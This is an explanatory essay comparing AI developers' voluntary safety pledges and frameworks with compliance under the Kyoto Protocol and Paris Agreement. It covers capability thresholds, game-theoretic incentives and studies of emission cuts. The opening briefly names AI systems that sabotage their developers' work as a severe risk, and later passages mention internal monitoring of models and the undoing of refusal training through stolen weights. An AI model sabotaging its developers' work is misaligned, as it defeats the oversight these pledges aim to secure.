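# Why AI developers keep or abandon voluntary safety pledges, judged by the record of the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements

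## What AI safety pledges and climate treaties have in common

A safety pledge is an AI developer's voluntary public promise about how it will test, protect, release or withhold its models. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many of these pledges, which concern severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that sabotage the work their developers give them. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law, but most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companies have kept some pledges and rewritten others, and some are hard for outsiders to check.

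Governments have been making promises to one another about climate change for much longer than AI developers have been making safety pledges, and they have tried two different designs. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted legally binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge. Climate agreements and AI safety pledges face a similar difficulty, because everyone gains if all hold back, but each would rather leave the holding back to others.

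### Three forms of pledge

Sometimes several companies make a joint pledge to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, made promises about "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the level of risk it would regard as intolerable. Each also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

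President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a more recent joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

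The Seoul signatories promised to write safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since followed. Developers often revise these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years.

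A company can also promise one specific thing, such as a share of its computing power for safety research. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company made this commitment without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators. It is fairly easy to check whether the testers have arrived, but harder to check a promised share of computing power, because an outsider would need to know the company's total and what it counts as safety research.

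### Thresholds and if-then commitments

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold is normally the first half of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

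Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of advice on weapons. The threshold is a model's ability to coach a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it to users only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

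The rule also has political appeal, because people who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can both accept it. It requires little beyond testing until the capability appears.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. An ideal experiment would have novices try to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and others with only search engines and textbooks, but nobody can run that. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, though this takes considerable money and time. In 2024 most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably well short of the threshold, provided the testers knew how to get its best work out of it. A good score doesn't show whether the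 model has crossed the threshold. Developers therefore usually leave a buffer by putting safeguards in place when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

Applying a rule that looks mechanical still takes a good deal of judgement, and in a voluntary framework the company that wants to sell the model makes most of those judgements. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

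Before Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, the policy was a plain if-then rule under which the company could deploy a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The 2026 text keeps the thresholds, but for each one it separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and security. The industry-wide standard calls for a strong argument that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

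### The two treaty designs

| | Kyoto Protocol (first period, 2008–2012) | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Governments negotiate the targets together | Each country sets its own |
| What is legally binding | The target itself, as a cap in tonnes | The duty to submit a pledge every five years and to report on it; reaching the target is not a legal duty |
| What the review covers | Each country's emissions, measured against its cap | Each country's progress reports and, every five years, the sum of all countries' efforts |
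| What follows a miss | The excess, plus 30 per cent, comes off the country's next cap | No penalty; a committee can offer help and advice |

Kyoto's targets averaged 5 per cent below 1990 emissions, according to the European Commission. Each country's percentage became an exact number of tonnes for the whole five years. The fifteen countries then in the European Union took on a joint cut of 8 per cent and divided it according to wealth, so Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28 per cent while Portugal could increase its own by 27 per cent. A binding target was therefore not always demanding. The penalty for missing a target was a deduction from the country's future cap, so a country could avoid it by refusing a future cap.

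The Paris Agreement uses a system called pledge and review, in which each party chooses its own pledge and the parties review pledges and results together at set intervals. A country's climate pledge is called its nationally determined contribution, or NDC.

The Seoul commitments resemble the Paris Agreement without its review process. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as each country sets its own NDC, and can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The commitments don't provide for signatories to review one another's frameworks together, and they set no consequences for a company that falls short. The White House accord comes slightly closer to Paris because its signatories agreed to meet regularly, but the meetings are for setting standards and best practices. Each company's own auditor checks its results.

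### Why each party is tempted to drop out

A simple numerical example shows the shared difficulty precisely. Two parties, A and B, could be countries deciding whether to cut emissions or companies deciding whether to delay a risky AI model. When either party holds back, both gain 2, but the one that holds back also loses 3. If both hold back, each gains 2 from its own restraint and 2 from the other's and loses 3, for a net gain of 1.

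| | B holds back | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A carries on | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back too and 2 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by carrying on. Either way, A gains 1 by carrying on, and so does B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 each. A promise alone does not change these payoffs.

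Restraint can become the better choice when the parties meet repeatedly. Suppose each holds back only as long as the other has always done so, and values the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one. Holding back for ever is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, or 1/(1 − *w*), while dropping out is worth 2 at once and 0 from then on. Restraint is therefore the better choice if *w* is at least one half. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because if each party expects the other not to hold back, neither may ever do so. And a developer that thinks a short lead could decide the contest will put *w* close to zero.

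All this assumes that B notices cheating at once. If A can cheat for two rounds before B finds out, it gets a payoff of 2 in both rounds, and *w* has to be at least 0.71. If A can hide its cheating for four rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.84. The sooner B can detect cheating, the less patient A has to be to keep its pledge.

Penalties directly change the payoffs. A party gains 1 by dropping out, so a certain penalty of more than 1 removes the temptation even in a single round. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty must exceed 4. Penalties also fail if offenders can escape them by leaving the agreement.

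Rewards for restraint could also remove the dilemma. Amodei argues that responsible conduct attracts staff and that rivals copy it once they start losing candidates over it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In the model, a company would hold back whatever its rival did if restraint brought it recruits or customers worth more than 1. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Still, companies do sometimes hold back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. On the numbers in the table, no company would do this on its own. The true costs may be lower than 3, or Anthropic may expect rivals or legislators to follow, but one case is not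 enough to tell which explanation is right.

The model fits climate better than AI in one respect. When one country emits a tonne less carbon dioxide, every other country benefits, more or less regardless of what those countries do. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that a lone pause in AI could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. If that is right, the benefit of one-sided restraint is smaller than the model's 2 and may even be negative, and it makes sense to promise restraint only if others do too. The argument also suits a company that would rather not pause, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

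### Keeping a promise and changing conduct

Compliance means that a party did what it promised, whatever the reason, so it can comply without changing its plans. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and is about to close its old coal plants because they lose money, which will cut its emissions to 85. If it then promises to reach 90, it will keep that promise by closing the plants as planned.

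Two further terms describe what went wrong. Depth is how much a promise asks beyond what the party would have done anyway, and effectiveness is how much the promise changed what the party did. Both are zero here. A second country, on course for 110, might also promise 90, make a serious effort and finish at 95. A ranking by compliance would put it below the first country because it broke its promise, even though that promise had a depth of 20 and, if it prompted the effort, an effectiveness of 15.

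AI pledges raise the same issue. Anthropic had already had a safety framework for eight months when it promised in Seoul to publish one, so that item required almost nothing new of it. Most of the other signatories still had to write theirs. Breaches can be just as minor. In its version history, Anthropic admits to once finishing a round of model tests three days late, which is non-compliance but little cause for concern.

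Finally, participation means which parties join an agreement and stay in it. Counting members can be misleading. Although 192 parties ratified Kyoto, it covered only about 18 per cent of global emissions, according to the European Commission. Participation also tends to fall as depth increases, because reluctant parties have more reason to stay out of an agreement that requires more of them.

Of the four, effectiveness is the most useful to know and the hardest to measure, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the promise. Climate analysts can at least forecast a country's emissions without the promise and compare them with its actual emissions. AI risk has no agreed unit, and nobody can reliably forecast what a developer would have released, and with what safeguards, had it promised nothing. The evidence on AI pledges is therefore mostly about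 compliance.

The record can begin to show which features of a promise are associated with its being kept. These may include how much the promise requires a party to disclose, whether it depends on what rivals do, how often anyone reviews it, how easily a party can leave, and whether a law backs it.

Because parties mostly choose these features for themselves, a second question is whether the features make parties keep their pledges or whether parties that would have kept them anyway choose the features. Suppose that five careful companies and five careless ones all make pledges, and only the careful ones invite outside auditors and keep their word. Audits would then coincide with kept promises in every case, even if no auditor had ever changed a company's behaviour. Separating the effect of the features from the character of the parties requires cases where one varies without the other.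 A company may rewrite its terms while its leadership stays the same, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or a legislature may impose the same terms on willing and unwilling companies alike. Such cases are few, and even they don't fully isolate the effect of the terms, because the technology and the competition have usually changed by the time the terms do.

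## What happened under Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol came into force only in February 2005, after enough countries had ratified it. Every country that still had a target when the first period ended in 2012 met it, although some did so by buying emission rights from others. Economists still disagree about how much the targets lowered emissions. In the second period, most of the world's largest emitters had no target.

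### Emission budgets and tradable units

Kyoto's caps, called assigned amounts, limited a country's total emissions over five years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, usually 1990, and promised an 8 per cent cut could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years, an average of 92 million a year. It could exceed 92 million tonnes in one year if it made up the difference in another. It held its assigned amount as units, each a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent quantity of another greenhouse gas.

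Countries could also enlarge their budgets. The *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), describes three market mechanisms for doing so. Under emissions trading, a country bought spare units from another country with a target. Under joint implementation, it paid for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target, and the host handed over some of its own units in return. Neither changed the total number of units, but the Clean Development Mechanism created new ones for projects in countries without targets, such as China and India. Outside these mechanisms, countries could earn units when activities such as planting forests removed more carbon from the air than they released.

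Credits do no harm to the climate if they fund projects that would not have gone ahead otherwise. But if an Indian company would have built its wind farm without the payment, each credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne with no extra cut to offset it. Credits could also cost far more than the cuts they paid for. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), notes that most of the early reductions involved HFCs, industrial gases that arise as a by-product of making refrigerants. He cites an estimate that manufacturers could have eliminated these gases for under €100 million, about €4.6 billion less than the credits cost. Some could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant itself, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant.

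Each country reported its emissions every year, and teams of outside experts reviewed the figures. The teams could refer problems to a Compliance Committee, which had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warnings, while the enforcement branch, whose members needed legal experience, ruled on whether a country had broken its commitments. The designers wanted independent experts to keep politics out of these judgements. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) concludes that they only partly succeeded.

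After the final review, countries had another 100 days to buy any units they lacked. A country complied if it then had enough units to cover its five years of emissions. Countries were supposed to make a significant share of the effort at home, but the rules did not limit how many units they could buy through emissions trading.

### The penalty for a shortfall

The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists three consequences for a country that still lacked enough units to cover its emissions after the 100 days. The country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for every tonne of excess, had to submit a plan for meeting its next target, and could not sell units until the enforcement branch restored that right.

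Suppose a country exceeds its emissions budget for the first period by 10 million tonnes. The enforcement branch deducts 13 million tonnes from its budget for the second period. Ten million of these make up for the excess, and the other 3 million are in effect a penalty for making the cuts late. A second budget of 400 million tonnes would therefore fall to 387 million.

The country, however, has to agree to its second budget, and Barrett points out that it can hold out for a generous one. If it secures 413 million tonnes, the deduction brings it back to 400 million and the penalty has no effect, which is why he calls it a "phantom" penalty. The country can also accept 400 million and miss again. If it emits the full 400 million against its reduced budget of 387 million, it is 13 million tonnes over, and at the same rate the deduction in a third period would be 16.9 million. The deduction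 grows, but the country can keep postponing the cuts. If it takes no second target, the penalty lapses.

Losing the right to sell units does little harm to a country that is short of them. It could hurt a large seller, but Barrett doubts that other countries would want to impose the penalty on one, because taking its units off the market would raise the price for buyers. The penalty also had a weaker legal standing than the targets. Kyoto's Article 18 requires an amendment, ratified by three-quarters of the parties, before any consequence of non-compliance can bind a country. Governments instead adopted the penalty by an ordinary decision.

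Barrett compares this with the World Trade Organization, where the injured party imposes the penalty. When the United States kept its steel tariffs after losing a case there, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett is less confident that trade sanctions would work for climate agreements, because severe threats are harder to believe, other countries might retaliate, and governments that expect real penalties may insist on weaker targets.

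### Who met the targets

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) checked every country's result against the final accounts, which became available at the end of 2015. Kyoto had set targets for 38 countries, but only 36 took part fully, because the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. All 36 complied, though nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and had to use the protocol's market mechanisms to do so.

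The nine countries that exceeded their targets were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, according to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), a summary from the journal's publisher. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the annual emissions that Kyoto capped. Four of them were also covered by the European Union's joint target, which allowed a member to miss its own share as long as the fifteen countries together met theirs.

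The 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of that margin came from the former Eastern Bloc. Russia and Ukraine had promised only to stay at their 1990 level, and their emissions collapsed along with their heavy industry soon after that year. By 2005 Russia was 29 per cent below its 1990 level and Ukraine 55 per cent below, according to figures Barrett reproduces. Their unused units became known as "hot air" because no climate policy had produced them. Paltsev (2000), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, was already discussing estimates of the surplus eight years before the first period began. Barrett treats the surplus as a concession made to get these countries to join.

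Buying hot air, or surplus units, lets a country meet its target without reducing emissions. If Spain exceeds its target by 10 million tonnes and buys 10 million surplus units from Ukraine, both countries comply, and both emit as much as they would have without the sale. A campaign newsletter, Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, reported that the price of such units fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012. At those prices, 10 million units would have cost €130 million in 2008 and less than €5 million in 2012.

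Shishlov and colleagues estimate hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Without it, the group would still have beaten its target by 0.2 billion tonnes, so the surplus alone does not explain the result. Including the United States and Canada would have cut the margin by about 1 billion tonnes, and the group would still have met its target. However, they tested these factors one at a time. They attribute another 0.4 billion tonnes to the rules for counting forests and other land. If the 2.4 billion margin already includes that allowance, as it appears to, removing both it and the hot air would leave the group 0.2 billion tonnes short. Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, worth 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could have closed that gap and left a margin of about 0.1 billion.

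The recession that began in 2008 also helped countries meet their targets. By 2009 industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 7 per cent, and *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2015) attributes a substantial part of that fall to the economic crisis. Without the recession, more countries would probably have had to buy emission units, and at higher prices.

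### Whether the targets cut emissions

Full compliance does not show how effective the targets were. Forecasts from the time give a rough idea of what the same countries would have emitted without them. Grubb, who edited the journal that published the compliance study, notes that emissions in the European Union and Japan were at least 20 per cent lower than central projections made after 1997, but the forecasters did not know that a recession was coming. Compliance cost the European Union less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP, between a tenth and a quarter of what many experts had predicted. That could mean either that climate policy was cheap or that the targets required little of it.

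Other researchers have compared countries with targets to countries without them. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), which covers 40 countries, reports that emissions per person rose by an average of 4 per cent in countries with targets and 20 per cent in countries without them between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. Much of this gap reflects the rapid growth of economies such as China's. Governments that already expected their emissions to fall may also have been more willing to accept a target.

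Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with the second problem by looking for something that made a country more likely to take a Kyoto target but did not itself affect emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, reasoning that governments that favour international treaties tend to join both. They also used past population growth, which was the better predictor. With these adjustments, they estimated that a Kyoto target lowered domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

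They then calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. If a German steelworks closes and its customers buy Chinese steel instead, Germany's emissions fall but its footprint does not. Kyoto targets had no measurable effect on footprints, while the ratio of imported carbon to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. Their *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011) found that countries with targets imported about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them. On this evidence, Kyoto moved emissions abroad and at best left the world total unchanged. However, the data end in 2007, before the five years in which the targets applied, so they cover only what countries did in preparation.

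Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso criticised the small sample, in which only 12 countries had no target, and thought the court was a weak basis for the comparison. Using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009, they paired each country that had a target with one that did not but had similar growth in income, population and emissions. They then compared how the two groups' emissions changed, and they too found a difference of about 7 per cent.

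*Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015) argues that results like these are spurious. Suppose emissions are flat both before and after the treaty in countries with targets, and rise by 10 per cent in each period in countries without them. A before-and-after comparison of the two groups would show a 10 per cent saving from the treaty, even though neither group's trend had changed. In the real data, too, emissions in the two groups were already diverging before 1997.

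Almer and Winkler therefore built a comparison, called a synthetic control, for each of 15 Western countries. It is a blend of places without targets, weighted to follow the country's emissions as closely as possible before the treaty. A synthetic Spain could be 60 per cent one US state and 40 per cent another, if that mixture had tracked Spanish emissions until then. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. They tried blends of other countries and blends of US states, and dated the treaty's effect from its adoption, its ratification or its entry into force. They found no significant and lasting reduction in any case. The method could detect large shocks, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Polish emissions. The published version states the result a little more cautiously, as "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

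Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a related method to the ratifying countries as a group. Her estimate again puts their emissions about 7 per cent below what they would have been without Kyoto. She attributes the difference between her result and Almer and Winkler's to the collective nature of the agreement. A difference is also to be expected statistically, because a 7 per cent gap can easily arise by chance in one country but is less likely to do so as an average across many.

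| Study | Countries with targets compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Countries without targets, adjusting for the kind of country that takes one | Domestic emissions about 7% lower, footprint unchanged |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Similar countries without targets | Emissions about 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | A separate blend of countries or US states for each country | No lasting significant effect in any country |
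| Maamoun | An estimated path without Kyoto for the whole group | Emissions about 7% lower |

The agreement on 7 per cent is weaker support than it looks, because the objection about diverging trends applies to the two earlier estimates. Maamoun's estimate is harder to dismiss, since she used a method designed to address that objection. Kyoto may also have affected the comparison countries. Clean Development projects lowered emissions in some of them, which would make Kyoto look less effective than it was, while factories moving there would make it look more effective. A modest cut in domestic emissions seems more likely than none. The case that Kyoto lowered world emissions is much weaker. In Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful*, Winkler doubts that anyone will ever have a definitive answer, though he is confident that any reductions were minimal.

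### Why so many countries complied

Political scientists were debating how to interpret high treaty compliance before Kyoto existed. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Treaties require consent, so governments rarely sign one that runs against their interests, and reassessing the advantage of every obligation would take considerable effort. States that fall short usually do so because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or administrative capacity, or social and economic change takes longer than the treaty allows. Chayes and Chayes therefore thought openness, technical help and discussion would achieve more than sanctions.

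In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high and sanctions were rare, but argued that both could simply reflect shallow promises. A state needs no threat to do what it would have done anyway. Deeper promises need stronger enforcement because a state gains more by breaking them. In the two-party example used earlier, each party gains 1 by dropping out. If the promise becomes twice as demanding and every payoff doubles, it gains 2. A guaranteed penalty of 1.5 would deter a party from dropping out of the first agreement but not the second. A good record on easy treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would keep hard ones without enforcement.

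Kyoto's designers drew on both views, so one branch of the compliance committee helped countries meet their targets and the other penalised those that missed them. The results mostly support the argument made by Downs and his co-authors. Russia and Ukraine met their targets, but those targets required no cuts beyond what would have happened anyway. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were 31 percentage points above its target, withdrew before the final accounting. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains Canada's withdrawal very well, since its target was a specific number and it is a rich country.

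Japan's emissions were 13 percentage points above its target in 2005 and still over it during the first commitment period. Japan declined a target for the second period, which would have spared it the deduction that was the formal penalty for missing the first. It covered its excess emissions anyway. The penalty cannot explain this, but a sense of obligation or concern for its reputation may. Compliance was cheap for Japan, however, so its conduct does not show what a government would do when compliance is expensive.

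### Who never had a target and who declined a second one

Most of the 192 parties to Kyoto never had a binding target. The protocol set none for developing countries, including China and India, and Barrett argues that they joined only because they had no targets. The United States had a target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but it was not bound by it because it did not ratify the protocol.

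For the second period, from 2013 to 2020, the participating countries agreed to a deeper overall cut of at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. Japan, New Zealand and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no new target. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were due to take part but dropped out, according to Trio (2024), in *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure*, a briefing for an environmental group. By his count, countries with first-period targets produced 38 per cent of world emissions in 1997, while those with second-period targets produced 11 per cent in 2012. Part of this decline came from rapid emissions growth in other countries. The European Commission puts the share at 18 per cent for the protocol as a whole, presumably using a different year or set of countries.

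Emissions from the countries that remained in the second period averaged about 74 per cent of the base-year level, below their combined limit of 81 per cent, although Norway and Switzerland again had to use the market mechanisms to meet their targets. But the European Union, including the United Kingdom, accounted for more than 85 per cent of the emissions covered, so the period was largely a test of one bloc that already had its own climate laws. World emissions in 2020 were about 50 per cent higher than in 1990.

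Kyoto's second set of targets did not take legal force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. The amendment containing them needed 144 acceptances and had 75 by the end of 2016, halfway through the period.

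## What happened under the Paris Agreement's self-chosen pledges

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and by November 2026 most of them had submitted a new pledge running to 2035. Many of the largest emitters are not on course to keep their pledges for 2030. Even if every country kept its pledges, the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century, while the agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

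### Which duties are binding

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and parts of it are legally binding. Under Article 4, each country must submit a pledge, submit another every five years and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it. Article 13 requires countries to report regularly on their emissions and progress. A country that submits no pledge is in breach even if its emissions halve. But countries have no legal duty to reach their targets, so one that promises a 40 per cent cut, makes a serious attempt and manages 30 per cent has broken no rule.

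Governments chose carefully between "shall" and "should" in the Paris Agreement. The final draft, from December 2015, stated that rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts. The United States objected because a binding target would probably have needed Senate approval, and the word became "should" shortly before governments adopted the text.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice interpreted the binding duties fairly strictly. It said that countries do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges. Each pledge should reflect the most the country can do, and the country must take measures reasonably capable of achieving it. But advisory opinions are not binding, and even under this interpretation a country is required only to make its best effort, not to achieve a particular result.

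A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance. It must take up a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a required report. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or technical support, recommend a plan, and publish a finding that the document is missing. It may not examine what a pledge contains, and a missed target is not grounds for a case. Article 15 describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it has none of the powers of Kyoto's enforcement branch.

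### Whether countries submit pledges and keep them

By 9 November 2026, 163 countries and other parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's UN climate conference. That is more than four-fifths of the agreement's members, but NDTV reported that only a third had met a September 2025 deadline.

Some countries had also not filed their first progress reports, which were due at the end of 2024. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. In the draft, negotiators urged countries without new pledges to submit them as soon as possible and encouraged those with missing reports to send them. So a country that neglects even a binding duty can expect little more than a reminder.

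The 2030 targets are not yet due, so analysts project each country's emissions under its current policies and compare the result with its pledge. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this every year for the G20, a group of large economies that produce about three-quarters of world emissions. In its 2025 assessment, seven G20 countries were likely to meet their 2030 pledges with existing policies, and nine were off track or uncertain, according to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. Together, the G20 countries were on course to emit 2 billion tonnes a year more than they had pledged, or up to 4 billion tonnes more if countries that beat their targets are not allowed to offset those that miss.

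The position had improved little a year later. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who helped write UNEP's next report, noted that many countries still needed stronger policies to meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035. Those on track had typically chosen targets that allowed much higher emissions than they were already heading for. Elliott (2026), in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, also calls the results of the countries' own reports "sobering".

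India promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 45 per cent by 2030. NDTV reported that it was likely to beat that target, although its emissions had just grown by 6.1 per cent in a year. If an economy triples in size and its emissions per unit of output fall by 45 per cent, its total emissions still rise by 65 per cent. Such a target may be reasonable for a poor country, but meeting it is little evidence of how much the pledge changed. China, too, tends to set modest targets and exceed them, according to analysts cited by Dawn. Its latest pledge is to bring emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

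### How far the pledges fall short of the goal

UNEP's 2026 report compares the new pledges with two paths for global emissions. One would probably keep warming below 2°C. The other allows for a peak of 1.7–1.8°C and a return to 1.5°C by 2100, because UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. The figures below come from the report's summary, as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

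| | Change from 2025 emissions by 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% lower | 11–15% lower |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% lower | 24% lower |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% lower | 45% lower |

If countries fully delivered their pledges, emissions in 2035 would still be 6 billion tonnes a year above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. Against the 1.5°C path that UNEP used a year earlier, the 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not progress, since UNEP replaced a path that had become impossible with one that allows more warming.

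Another UN report, published six days after UNEP's, gave a lower estimate of the cuts. According to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), it found that the latest pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, against a required cut of roughly 60 per cent. The 60 per cent looks like an older benchmark for 1.5°C that counts from 2019. The two reports therefore probably use different starting years, and they may also include different pledges, but the pledges fall far short by either estimate.

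Temperature projections show that weak pledges are a larger problem than weak delivery. UNEP expects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, finds an even smaller difference in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026): 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Perfect compliance would therefore lower warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C, and most of the remaining gap comes from emissions cuts that countries never promised. Many countries have also announced long-term goals of net zero emissions. UNEP's estimate falls to 2.1°C if they achieve those as well, but these goals are decades away.

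Defenders of the agreement point to a longer trend. According to the conference draft, some projections made before Paris had the world warming by more than 4°C, compared with 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans. Diplomats were assessing their own treaty in that draft, and they compared a forecast of what would happen with one that assumes every country carries out its plans. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that world emissions have also grown more slowly, by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015.

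It is hard to tell how much of this the agreement caused. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Some countries would have built them just to save money. The gains have also slowed. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies has barely changed in five years. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

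### What experts thought of the pledges

The 2030 results are not in, so the views of people who negotiate and study climate policy are another source of evidence. Between September 2020 and January 2021, three researchers surveyed 829 of these people from more than 150 countries. They were 599 people who had represented their governments at UN climate conferences and 230 scientists who had written or reviewed reports for the UN's climate science panel. Slightly under half of those who opened the survey answered the relevant questions.

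Respondents rated on five-point scales how ambitious their own country's pledge was, given its economic strength, and how confident they were that the country would keep it. They also rated the pledges of several other large emitters. The researchers measured credibility by respondents' confidence in their own country's pledge and tested what predicted that confidence.

Respondents who thought a pledge ambitious were more likely to expect their country to keep it. This contradicted much of the theory, including Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states break deep promises more readily than shallow ones. If governments can promise whatever they like without penalty, the boldest promises should be the least believable. The researchers concluded that the Paris approach was working, because a government that chooses its own pledge can offer what it is able to carry out.

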